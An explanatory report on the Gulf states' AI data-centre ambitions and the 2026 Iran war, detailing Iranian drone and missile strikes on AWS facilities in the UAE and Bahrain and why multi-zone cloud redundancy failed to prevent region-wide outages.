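# The Iran War and the Gulf's Plans for AI Data Centres

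## The Gulf's AI plans and the war that interrupted them

The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. Oil and gas made them rich, and since 2017 several of them have tried to use part of that wealth to build a new industry, running computers for artificial intelligence. By early 2026 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had announced data centres many times larger than all the region's existing ones combined, mostly with American partners and American chips. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired back at Israel and the Gulf states, hit data centres belonging to Amazon, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which most of the Gulf's oil and gas reaches the sea. By May many news outlets were asking whether the plans could survive.

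### Data centres, megawatts and what the computers do

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Most data centres store files, run websites and process payments. An AI data centre holds mainly graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them. The chips in one system exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. A single cabinet can therefore draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet of ordinary servers. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the cooling plant must remove.

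The industry measures a data centre's size by its electrical power, because power usually limits how many chips a site can run. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Both measure how fast a site can draw electricity, not the total it uses. A 1 GW site running at full power for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. The four reactors at Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear power station, have a combined capacity of 5.6 GW, so a 1 GW data centre would take most of the output of one reactor. Announced figures are not always comparable, because some count only the electricity for the computers and others cover the whole site, including cooling.

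Estimates of cost vary even more. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, puts the cost of 1 GW at $10–20 billion "or more". That looks low. The same paper cites a McKinsey projection that expanding the world's AI capacity from about 44 GW to 156 GW by 2030 will cost $5.2 trillion, which works out at about $46 billion for each added gigawatt. The $10–20 billion range probably covers the building, power and cooling but few of the chips.

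A hyperscaler is a cloud computing company that rents out computing power on a very large scale from data centres around the world. The main examples are Amazon, through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Alexander adds Meta and estimates that the four companies operate about a third of the world's data-centre capacity. They planned to spend a combined $650 billion on new equipment and buildings in 2026. The Gulf states' own people and businesses could hardly use several gigawatts of AI computing, so the hyperscalers, and AI developers such as OpenAI, matter to the plans as tenants at least as much as they do as builders.

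The computers do two different jobs, training and inference. Training means building an AI model by processing large amounts of data, and it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. No customer is waiting for the result from minute to minute, and engineers save their progress at intervals, so after a power cut they can resume from the last saved point if the chips still work. A training site can therefore be far from users, in a place where electricity is cheap. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes little computing, but it has to arrive within seconds, at any hour, and an outage affects customers immediately. Distance adds delay, which gives operators a reason to put inference close to users. The Gulf offered cheap power for training and a location between Europe, Asia and Africa for inference.

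### How the plans arose

In 2017 the UAE launched a national AI strategy and appointed Omar bin Sultan Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI. Alexander recalls that some people mocked this step as premature. That year Bahrain adopted a "Cloud First" policy, under which government bodies were to consider cloud services before buying their own servers. The policy helped attract AWS, which opened a region (its term for a geographic cluster of data centres) there in 2019. It was the first hyperscale cloud site in the Gulf. Qatar published an AI strategy in 2019. Saudi Arabia set up a data and AI authority that year and published its strategy in 2020. Kuwait, with similar resources, had no national strategy until 2024.

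These early policies dealt mostly with government services, research and ordinary cloud computing. Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the UAE's oil, also opened a graduate university for AI in 2019. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the sums involved grew far beyond what a ministry or a university could handle, and the work passed to a handful of companies under state or royal control:

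- G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the emirate's ruler, formed it in 2018. It has developed language models, built applications and invested in data centres.
- Khazna, which G42 and MGX own, builds data centres and operates most of those in the UAE.
- MGX is an investment firm that G42 set up in 2024 with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), once AI needed more capital than G42 could supply. It aims for a portfolio of $100 billion, and much of its money goes abroad: it was a founding investor in Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI and Oracle.
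- Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, which launched it in May 2025. It took over an Arabic language model from the Saudi data authority and later merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company.
- Qai is the Qatari counterpart. The Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in December 2025.

The companies compete, but Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, has argued that the Gulf states should share infrastructure and investment funds. Alexander sees some logic in the idea but no sign that anyone is acting on it.

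President Donald Trump's tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025 brought American companies into these national efforts. During the visit, Abu Dhabi announced a 5 GW data-centre campus to be built with American companies, and Saudi Arabia announced a target of 6.6 GW within a decade. Humain then made a series of agreements with American technology firms, some of which promised to contribute their own money.

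### The bet and its scale

The Gulf states have cheap electricity, governments with money to invest, and rulers who can approve large projects quickly. American AI companies were short of all three at home. The Gulf states were betting that if enough of these companies came, income from computing could eventually replace some of their oil income, and their gas fields and solar farms would gain large new customers nearby.

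According to Alexander, the Gulf states sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, 13% of their combined output, and their sovereign wealth funds hold more than $5 trillion. The contrast in speed with the United States had also been growing. American residents who feared higher electricity bills had by then blocked or delayed dozens of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars, whereas in the Gulf protest is rare and the state sets household electricity prices. Alexander concedes that when a few people can make decisions quickly, they can also put capital into unproductive schemes or reverse a policy overnight.

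The reasoning behind the Gulf's AI plans overlooked physical safety. The opening summary of Alexander's paper lists seven sources of the Gulf's advantage, and safety is not among them: political leadership, capital, electricity, talent, location, business conditions and international partnerships. Alexander had finished the original draft in late February 2026, days before the war, and then added a final section on the damage and how to limit it. The omission was not unusual, because investors had long treated Dubai and Doha as safe places in a dangerous region, and the AI plans relied on that reputation.

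Alexander cites a Gulf Data Center Association count of around 1 GW of data-centre capacity installed or under construction across the Gulf at the end of 2024, most of it for conventional cloud work. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had about 40% each and Qatar 10%. The Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi target alone come to 11.6 GW, and a $20 billion joint venture between Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield implied several gigawatts more. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, estimates that the United States had about 15 GW of AI computing at the start of 2026, roughly three-quarters of the world's total. The Gulf was thus proposing to build an amount approaching what the United States already had. Nearly all of it had yet to be built. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi was due during 2026, and most of the campus had no published completion date.

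### From the first strikes to the April ceasefire

American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Within hours Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel and at the countries that host American forces. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular military, named four American bases as its targets, in Qatar, Kuwait, the UAE and Bahrain. Saudi Arabia reported attacks on Riyadh and on its oil-producing Eastern Province the same day. On 1 March two drones reportedly hit the port of Duqm in Oman, so Iran's retaliation had reached all six Gulf states in about a day and a half.

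Much of the damage from missiles, drones and falling debris was to sites with no military use. A hotel burned in Dubai, Kuwait's international airport was hit, and early on 1 March an attack set fire to an AWS data centre in the UAE. Washington had not consulted its allies before starting the war, as PBS News' *With shifting Iran rhetoric following U.S. elections* (2026) points out, but they have had to deal with the economic consequences since.

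The Strait of Hormuz runs between Iran and Oman and is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Before the war it carried a fifth of the world's trade in oil and liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Discuss Peace Deal, Restarting Shipping* (2026). The IRGC began warning ships off by radio on 28 February, and on 2 March a senior officer confirmed that Iran had closed the passage. Iran attacked some ships with missiles, drones and small boats, and laid mines. Insurers then withdrew cover, and most owners kept their ships away. Tanker traffic fell almost to nothing, except for ships from countries Iran regarded as friendly, including China, India and Pakistan. Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126. In late April the United Nations' shipping agency counted about 2,000 ships and 20,000 seafarers stuck inside the Gulf.

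Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire, which the United States and Iran agreed to on the evening of 7 April (8 April in Iran). The fighting had lasted nearly six weeks, according to *As a Strait of Hormuz standoff grows* (2026) by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The truce was in trouble within a day. Israel attacked Lebanon, which it did not regard as part of the deal, and Iran shut the strait again in response, while more drones and missiles hit Iran and Gulf Arab states, Fortune (2026) reported on 9 April. Peace talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April. The next day, with Iran still obstructing the Gulf's shipping, the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire without setting an end date.

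### The June agreement and the fighting that followed

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that was meant to end the war and open 60 days of negotiation on a permanent settlement. CFR's *Strait of Hormuz traffic faced a long road to recovery* describes it as essentially a deal about the strait, under which Iran would let commercial ships through safely and the United States would ease sanctions. It worked briefly, with tankers sailing on 18 June and the United States lifting its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026).

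But the two governments had not settled who controlled the waterway. Iran wanted other countries to recognise its authority there and its right to charge fees, and two senior Iranian sources told MarineLink that it would use force if necessary to get this. On 25 June a drone damaged a container ship off Oman. Al-Monitor's *US strikes Iran sites after cargo ship attack* (2026) reports that American aircraft then struck Iranian coastal sites, Iran attacked American sites in the Gulf, and a US official announced on 28 June that both sides had agreed to stop.

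The halt lasted little more than a week. Iran hit several tankers on 6 and 7 July, including one carrying Qatari gas, and the United States reimposed oil sanctions and launched a new wave of strikes. The April ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the United States resumed its blockade on 14 July. The heaviest fighting since the spring followed, with about two weeks of sustained bombardment before a pause in the last days of the month, according to Fortune's *U.S. and Iran edge toward talks as Hormuz shipping hits three-week low* (2026). American forces targeted Iran's coast and infrastructure.

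Another truce of sorts followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counts two major diplomatic efforts since February, both of which produced a pause but no lasting agreement. By the end of the month the United States had left the talks and was relying on economic pressure, while Qatar's prime minister travelled to Tehran to argue for reopening the strait, as CP24's *Iran war mediators focus on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported. Strikes also continued. On 30 August the United States bombed military sites on Larak Island, in the strait, and the IRGC responded by striking American bases in Jordan. On 5 September American forces attacked three Iranian ships, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American aircraft carrier and a destroyer. Later that month Iran offered to reopen the strait within seven days if Washington met its conditions,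 but Trump rejected the plan.

### The position in December 2026

News reports from the autumn disagree about whether the war is still going on, though the disagreement is mostly about words. In early November Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* described negotiations to avoid a return to war, as though the war had stopped. Two weeks later Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described a conflict nearly nine months old, with talks frozen and the American blockade still in place. The April ceasefire ended in July, and no signed agreement has replaced it, but neither side has resumed bombardment on the scale of March or July. American forces still carry out occasional strikes, such as those on Iran's Qeshm Island on 2 November, and Iran still attacks ships.

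Diplomacy has changed direction from week to week. On the eve of the American midterm elections of 3 November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance spoke of progress, Iran offered to reopen the strait in two days if its terms were met, and oil fell by more than 8% in a day, as Gulf News reported. Iran's terms included an end to the war on all fronts, the release of its frozen assets, and the lifting of oil sanctions and the blockade. By 12 November Trump was writing that "we've got their Strait!" and seemed to have lost interest in a deal, according to International Business Times' *Trump Appears to Dismiss Talks Between JD Vance and Top Iran Officials* (2026). On 20 November the United States tightened the blockade and warned that it might use force against ships that took on cargo from Iranian vessels. As of 5 December there was no settlement.

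The strait is partly open. Iran says it is closed to ships without Iranian permission, but the US military rejects this and escorts tankers along the southern side, near Oman. In early September as few as ten cargo ships a day were getting through. By mid-October the data firm Kpler estimated that about 14 million barrels of oil a day were leaving through Hormuz, 82% of the level before the war. That figure includes cargoes moved from ship to ship in the Gulf of Oman. In the same week UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British office that collects reports from merchant ships, put traffic by vessels of all kinds some 70% below normal. Both figures can be right, because a fairly small number of large tankers can carry a lot of oil while container ships and bulk carriers stay away.

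Passage also remains dangerous. Twelve ships reported attacks in the week of 5–11 October, the most in any week since the war began. An information centre that the US Navy oversees counted 17 ships attacked between 1 and 29 November and rated the threat "severe". It knew of no attacks in the last three days of that period, but a day later reports came in of two on 28 November, on a tanker off Oman and a tug off the UAE.

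## The attacks on Amazon's data centres

AWS had two regions in the Gulf when the war began, one in Bahrain and a newer one in the UAE. It divides each region into at least three availability zones (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A zone is a group of data centres with its own power, cooling and network links. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, but far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. AWS numbers its zones and does not usually disclose how many buildings they contain.

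Iranian drones damaged AWS buildings in both regions at the start of March. Bahrain had a second disruption on 24 March, though it is unclear whether it involved a hit, and Iran struck there again in April and July. AWS described the damage from individual strikes only for the attacks at the start of March. Evidence for the later incidents comes from Bahrain's government, Iran, satellite data and customers whose software failed.

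### The strikes of 1 and 2 March

At about 4.30 pm local time on Sunday 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in zone 2 of AWS's UAE region, "creating sparks and fire". 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes this description from an early AWS message to customers. Firefighters shut off the mains supply and the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Customers soon reported failures in zone 3 as well.

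The problems in Bahrain seem to have begun the next day. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the notices AWS posted about Bahrain, begins shortly before 9 a.m. Bahrain time on 2 March. Operators normally learn of a power failure within minutes, so the damage probably occurred that morning. Several reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, instead date all the damage to 1 March. AWS at first blamed a "localized power issue" in a single zone and advised customers to use other zones.

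AWS gave the cause about 18 hours after that first notice, saying that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had exploded close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes had caused structural damage and cut power, and fighting the fires had caused water damage. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* identifies the weapons used in the UAE as Shahed 136s, Iranian propeller-driven drones that explode on impact.

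Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain facility was a deliberate target, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). AWS would not comment on the claim. The physical evidence supports it only weakly, because a drone that lands nearby may have missed the data centre or been aimed at something else. Just Security leaves both possibilities open. It is also unclear whether anyone was hurt. When DefenseScoop asked AWS, a spokesperson pointed to the public updates, which did not answer the question (*Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*).

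### One direct hit in the UAE, or two

AWS and Alexander both say the March strikes damaged three sites, but they differ on how many were hit directly. AWS reported two direct hits in the UAE, while Alexander describes one direct hit and two cases of damage from nearby strikes.

An internal Amazon document probably explains the difference. Business Insider saw it in early March, and JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* carries its report. Amazon's staff recorded a "direct impact" and "major structural damage" at a building coded DXB62, and an "indirect impact" at a second, DXB61, which shut down on the Sunday after a small fire. A third, DXB60, had only lost its wifi. DXB is the code for Dubai's main airport, so all three buildings are probably in or near the city. Counting DXB62 as the only direct hit, and DXB61 and the Bahrain site as near misses, gives Alexander's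 version.

AWS's public account is somewhat better supported than the internal document. The company gave it to customers who had to act on it, more than a day after the first strike. The internal document was a working record from sites that staff had just evacuated, and it is known publicly only through Business Insider's report. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* gives both descriptions without noting that they differ.

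The two descriptions may be compatible, because a data-centre site includes generators, cooling plant and open ground as well as server halls. A drone that exploded beside the generators would have struck the facility directly and the server hall indirectly.

The damage in the UAE was uneven. In March, AWS told customers that it expected zone 3 to recover before zone 2, according to an update reproduced in *Major Service Disruption*, by the software company Securiti. In September, AWS gave up on recovering data held only in zone 2, while work on zone 3 continued. This fits the document's description of one badly damaged building and one with a small fire if DXB62 is in zone 2, but AWS has not said which building belongs to which zone.

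### How a small strike disables a data centre

The document and AWS's notices show how damage to a small part of a data centre can stop all of it. At DXB62, the attack knocked 19 racks (cabinets of servers) offline, 14 of them running EC2, AWS's main service for renting out computing power. A large cloud data centre can hold thousands of racks. Amazon still evacuated its staff and closed the building.

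Engineers have to check that a damaged roof or wall will hold before anyone can work beneath it. After an attack, the authorities may also control access. Nobody could enter DXB61 without government approval, even though its fire was small and already out.

In an ordinary power cut, batteries keep a data centre's servers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. But firefighters cannot safely spray water around live high-voltage equipment, so in the UAE they shut down the generators along with the mains, and even fully working backup power could not have kept the servers running.

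Without power, cooling stops, and servers still running on batteries soon overheat. DXB62's air handlers, which blow cooled air through the halls, went off when the electricity failed. Some also had mechanical faults, so restoring power would not have restarted all of them. Much of the cooling and power equipment is easier to hit than the servers, because chillers and generators usually stand outdoors or on the roof to release heat and exhaust. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has pointed out that losing some chillers can take a whole site offline, as Kahn reports.

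Water at DXB62 reached a depth of 3 to 4 centimetres before falling below 1 centimetre. Even water this shallow adds to the damage, because cables and electrical connections often run at floor level, and technicians have to dry and inspect them before restoring power. Smoke and damp can also ruin servers that the explosion did not damage.

The repairs have to be done in order, because electricians can't go in until the structure is safe, and servers can't run for long until the cooling has electricity. AWS's forecasts for Bahrain show how hard the repair time was to estimate. On the afternoon of 2 March it expected recovery to take "at least a day", and it gave the same estimate the next morning. Later that day it stopped posting public updates on Bahrain and began writing to affected customers directly.

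The count of 19 racks was also early. Six months later AWS wrote off all the data that customers had kept only in zone 2, a far greater loss than damage to 19 racks would explain. Either staff had not yet found most of the damage when they wrote the document, or the equipment deteriorated while nobody could reach it.

### The claim to be the first

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and studies their failures, called the March strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, Tom's Hardware reports. DefenseScoop cites several analysts who said this was "likely" the first publicly confirmed case of combat damaging an American company's hyperscale data centre. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* cites a Reuters statement that no military had directly targeted a major American technology firm's data centres before. Kahn makes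 the broadest claim, writing that this was believed to be the first deliberate air strike on data centres of any kind.

Kahn's version is too broad, because Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian cruise missile had hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in that year's invasion. The narrower claims hold up because the target of the March attack belonged to one of the world's largest cloud companies, which confirmed the damage within two days. The hits in the UAE are enough to support these claims, whatever Iran intended in Bahrain.

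### Bahrain on 24 March and 1 April

The Bahrain region still had one zone out of service when it was disrupted again on 24 March. Kong, an American software company that ran part of its service there, logged rising errors at 2.19 a.m. Bahrain time, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Reuters reported a disruption linked to drone activity, the second that month. AWS did not post it as a new event on its dashboard, where the latest update still dated from 3 March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*.

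It remains unclear what happened that night. In an undated statement on the Bahrain region, Amazon blamed "the ongoing conflict" and did not mention a strike. Iran is not known to have claimed one. Kong's log is good evidence that something failed, but a customer's error rates cannot show whether a drone hit a building or debris cut a power line. The event is therefore best recorded as a disruption during drone attacks rather than a confirmed hit.

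The evidence for a strike on 1 April is much stronger. Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations. Network World's *Amazon Middle East datacenter suffers second drone hit* (2026) describes the strike as a drone attack on an AWS site run by Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator.

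The IRGC had threatened American technology companies the day before the strike. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC said afterwards it was targeting data centres that supported its enemy's military and intelligence operations. Amazon declined to discuss any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

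On 2 April AWS's public status page listed services in Bahrain as "impacted", the lowest of its three levels of disruption, but reports from its customers were more alarming. The database company MongoDB had warned on 1 April that clusters in Bahrain might not work normally and that nobody could modify them (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). On 2 April Kong said that it did not know when its Bahrain service would return, and the title of its outage report mentioned the loss of "multiple availability zones". More than one zone in Bahrain was therefore out of action before the ceasefire of 7 April.

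Atalan writes in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that fragments from an aerial interception hit a building in Dubai belonging to Oracle, another American cloud company, and caused minor damage. Atalan does not describe the building as a data centre, and falling debris is poor evidence that Iran was aiming at it.

### No new strike in late April or May

Some later accounts suggest that Iran attacked AWS again during the spring ceasefire. Goldman, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, dates the "initial" attack on the Bahrain data centre to 30 April. That date is almost certainly wrong, because the damage in Bahrain happened almost two months earlier.

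On 30 April, Amazon said that restoring its operations in the UAE would take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The announcement prompted more headlines. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported the same estimate, with a warning that strikes could resume if the truce failed. Neither article describes a new attack, and there is no good evidence of one in late April or early May.

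### The July missile strikes

Iran attacked again on 21 July, two weeks after the fighting had resumed. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC announced it had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. The IRGC said the strike was retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear power station under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran. Iranian state media said the weapons were cruise missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Cruise missiles fly faster than the drones used in March and usually carry much larger warheads.

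The announcement mentioned one data centre, but the detailed satellite images that the IRGC then released through Tasnim, a state-backed news agency, showed heavy damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Bloomberg then examined images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites and found damage at both sites. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, judged that the location and apparent timing of the damage were consistent with the Iranian images.

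Farrar added that the European pictures did not show the extent of the damage. Each pixel in a Sentinel-2 image covers a square at least ten metres across, so the images can show that part of a large roof has changed, but not whether the servers beneath it survived. Goldman writes that satellite imagery showed "extensive damage", but the only images detailed enough to show this came from Iran. Amazon declined to comment. Independent evidence supports the claim that Iran hit both sites, but only the IRGC's statements and pictures support the claim that it destroyed them.

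Batelco runs the Askar facility, which houses AWS equipment, according to ICTbusiness. The April strike also hit a Batelco-run AWS site, so Iran may well have struck the same site twice. If the Bahrain building damaged in March was one of the two in the July images, Iran has hit or damaged four AWS sites, two in each country. That would fit Goldman's count of at least five data centres attacked in the war, one of them an Iranian facility that the United States struck.

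The July attack caused little further disruption. Tom's Hardware reports that AWS had already classed its Gulf sites as "hard down", or completely out of service, between late March and early April, and had moved customers elsewhere. The missiles may still have destroyed equipment that AWS was hoping to salvage.

### The state of the sites

AWS gave its latest detailed assessment on 15 September. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS could not restore anything that customers in the UAE had kept only in zone 2. Nor could it restore anything held only in Bahrain, where the whole region was in effect offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand. AWS did not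 say how much of that damage dated from March, April or July.

AWS was still trying to recover customers' systems and data in the other two UAE zones. One of them, zone 1, had worked normally in early March apart from some knock-on faults, and AWS did not explain why it now listed that zone as affected. In the notice, reproduced on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, AWS also said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE. It gave no reopening date and promised only an update "in the coming months".

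## How the outages spread and why backup sites did not prevent them

AWS designs a region so that customers can keep working if one availability zone fails. When a zone in the UAE failed on 1 March, many customers did keep working. A second zone failed the next morning, and services stopped across the region.

### How a cloud region copes with a failure

A region's zones share as little equipment as possible. According to AWS's technical guide *Availability Zones*, they draw power from different substations and connect to one another over more than one fibre route. AWS also updates software in different zones at different times, so a faulty update cannot break them all at once.

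The distance between zones is a compromise between safety and speed. A bank's database may have to record each payment in two zones before confirming it (synchronous copying), and every kilometre between them adds delay. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back. Data Center Dynamics quotes AWS executive Peter DeSantis as saying that more distance always lowers the risk but that "after a handful of miles, there are diminishing returns". That is reasonable for fires and tornadoes but not for Shahed drones, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

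Some AWS services, including the EC2 computing service and EBS, which supplies its virtual disks, run in a single zone that the customer chooses. AWS's *Zonal services* states that these "fail independently" in each zone. A customer who wants protection against a zone failure has to pay for a second set of machines in another zone and arrange for traffic to switch over.

Other services cover the whole region, and AWS itself copies their data across zones. The most important are S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3* says that the standard version of S3 keeps data in at least three zones and can withstand the loss of an entire zone. AWS designs it to preserve 99.999999999% of objects over a year. At that rate, a customer with ten million files would expect to lose one every 10,000 years.

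### From one failed zone to two

For most of the first day, the multi-zone design worked. After the strike on zone 2, AWS redirected most services' traffic to the other two zones, and S3 kept working normally. That evening, AWS told customers that those already running applications across several zones were unaffected.

Customers who had to start replacement machines had more trouble. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of AWS's notices, records a rush of demand in the two working zones and errors in the software that assigns network addresses. Some customers could not move their public internet addresses from failed machines to new ones. AWS fixed this at about 6 a.m. local time on 2 March, more than 13 hours after the strike.

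Four hours later zone 3 began to fail. Nobody could start new machines anywhere in the region, although those already running in zone 1 were supposed to keep going. S3 and DynamoDB returned many errors.

One healthy zone was not enough because of how these services store data. DynamoDB keeps three copies of each item in different zones and accepts a change only when two of them have recorded it. Without that rule, two halves of a broken network could accept contradictory changes, such as two withdrawals of the same money. When two zones are down, the remaining copy is not a majority, so DynamoDB cannot accept changes. S3 probably had a similar problem. Large storage systems usually split each file into fragments, with some to spare, and one zone may hold too few to rebuild the file.

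The failure then spread to services that had lost no equipment but relied on S3 and DynamoDB. These services included Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, and CloudWatch, which monitors customers' systems. The management console, the website customers use to control their machines, also stopped working properly. Many customers therefore lost their usual tools for moving their systems out of the region just as AWS was advising them to do so.

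AWS's engineers tried to work around the damage with software. By the evening of 3 March, customers could save new files in S3 and read them back, but reading many of the older files depended on repairs to the buildings. DynamoDB was still unreliable, and AWS was limiting how many new machines customers could start. AWS then gave no further detailed public update on the UAE for several weeks.

### Which businesses stopped, and for how long

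The AWS outage disrupted banks and apps used by the general public. Tom's Hardware lists disruptions at Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, three of the UAE's largest banks. It also lists the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and Careem, a taxi and delivery app. The news service EnterpriseAM adds Talabat, a food-delivery app, and Sarwa, an investment app.

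Several of these companies recovered within days. EnterpriseAM reported that Careem, Talabat, Alaan, Sarwa and Hubpay were running again soon after AWS disclosed the drone strikes. EnterpriseAM's own website also went down, and its staff moved it to an AWS region in another country and restored missing data by hand from computers in their office. A news site can do that in a few days, but a bank has to account for every transaction. It is less clear how long the banks' problems lasted.

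Companies that sold software hosted in the region had a harder time. Around 10 March Securiti regained its connection to a database in the UAE and offered to copy customers' records abroad. Lambda was also recovering by then, but at the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times. The apps had come back quickly, while the region was still disrupted, because their owners had found other places to run them.

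### The chance to leave Bahrain

Customers of AWS's Bahrain region had more warning. The region lost one zone on 2 March, and AWS began advising customers that day to copy their data elsewhere. MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies on AWS's machines, still listed one damaged zone in its log on 25 March. A day later it warned that nobody could alter databases in Bahrain, and by 1 April customers could no longer run them, move them, or restore them from backups held there.

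Customers therefore had a little over three weeks to get their data out. AWS said in its September notice, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, that most used this time. It attributed the region-wide outage to the loss of a second zone in April. Judging by MongoDB's log, getting data out seems to have become difficult or impossible some days before the region went offline, at least for MongoDB's customers.

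Bahrain would have been a natural backup for a company in the UAE because it is close enough for data to travel between them with little delay. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) lists standby use among AWS's goals for its regions. AWS isolates regions from one another more strictly than it isolates zones within a region, which protects one region from software faults in another, but both Gulf regions were within range of the same Iranian weapons. On 2 March AWS suggested that customers in the UAE move, "ideally" to Europe. Its later notices added the United States and Asia Pacific.

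### The assumption that zones fail independently

The case for using several zones is that they are unlikely to all be down at once. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* gives the chance that two independent systems are both down as the chance for one multiplied by the chance for the other. If each is down 1% of the time, both would be down at the same time 0.01% of the time.

The same method works for a region with three zones. Suppose each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and the failures are unrelated. Any given pair of zones is then down together for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time. There are three pairs, so at least two zones are down for about three millionths of the time, or roughly 95 seconds a year.

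Suppose there is also a 1-in-100 chance each year that a single event disables two zones for a month. On average, this would keep both zones down for 1/100 × 1/12 of the time, which is about 830 parts in a million, or a little over seven hours a year. That is nearly 280 times as much double-zone downtime as all the unrelated failures cause. The two amounts would be equal only if the shared event happened about once every 28,000 years.

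These figures are only illustrative, but they show why better equipment would not have helped much. Halving each zone's ordinary downtime cuts the three parts in a million to less than one but does not change the 830 from a month-long event. A month is not a pessimistic assumption, since the UAE region has been out of normal service for nine months. An event of that length with the same 1-in-100 chance would add 7,500 parts in a million.

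AWS's engineers knew that shared failures matter. Brooker (2023), an engineer at the company, gives a formula for a group of computers in one data centre:

Availability of the system = D × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

Here A is the share of the time that each computer works, N is the number of computers, and D is the share of the time that the data centre works. With three computers that each work 99% of the time, the part in brackets comes to 99.9999%. But if the data centre works only 99.9% of the time, the whole system cannot work more than 99.9% of the time, however many computers the owner adds. The same limit applies to a region with many zones, with the safety of the country in place of D.

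The guide on availability zones lists the shared disasters that AWS had planned for, including power cuts, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but it does not list war. War was a plausible risk in the Gulf, since drones and missiles had hit Saudi Arabia's largest oil-processing plant in 2019 and Yemen's Houthi movement had attacked Abu Dhabi in 2022. Distance between sites makes it unlikely that accidents will hit two of them at once, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can deliberately target each site with a drone.

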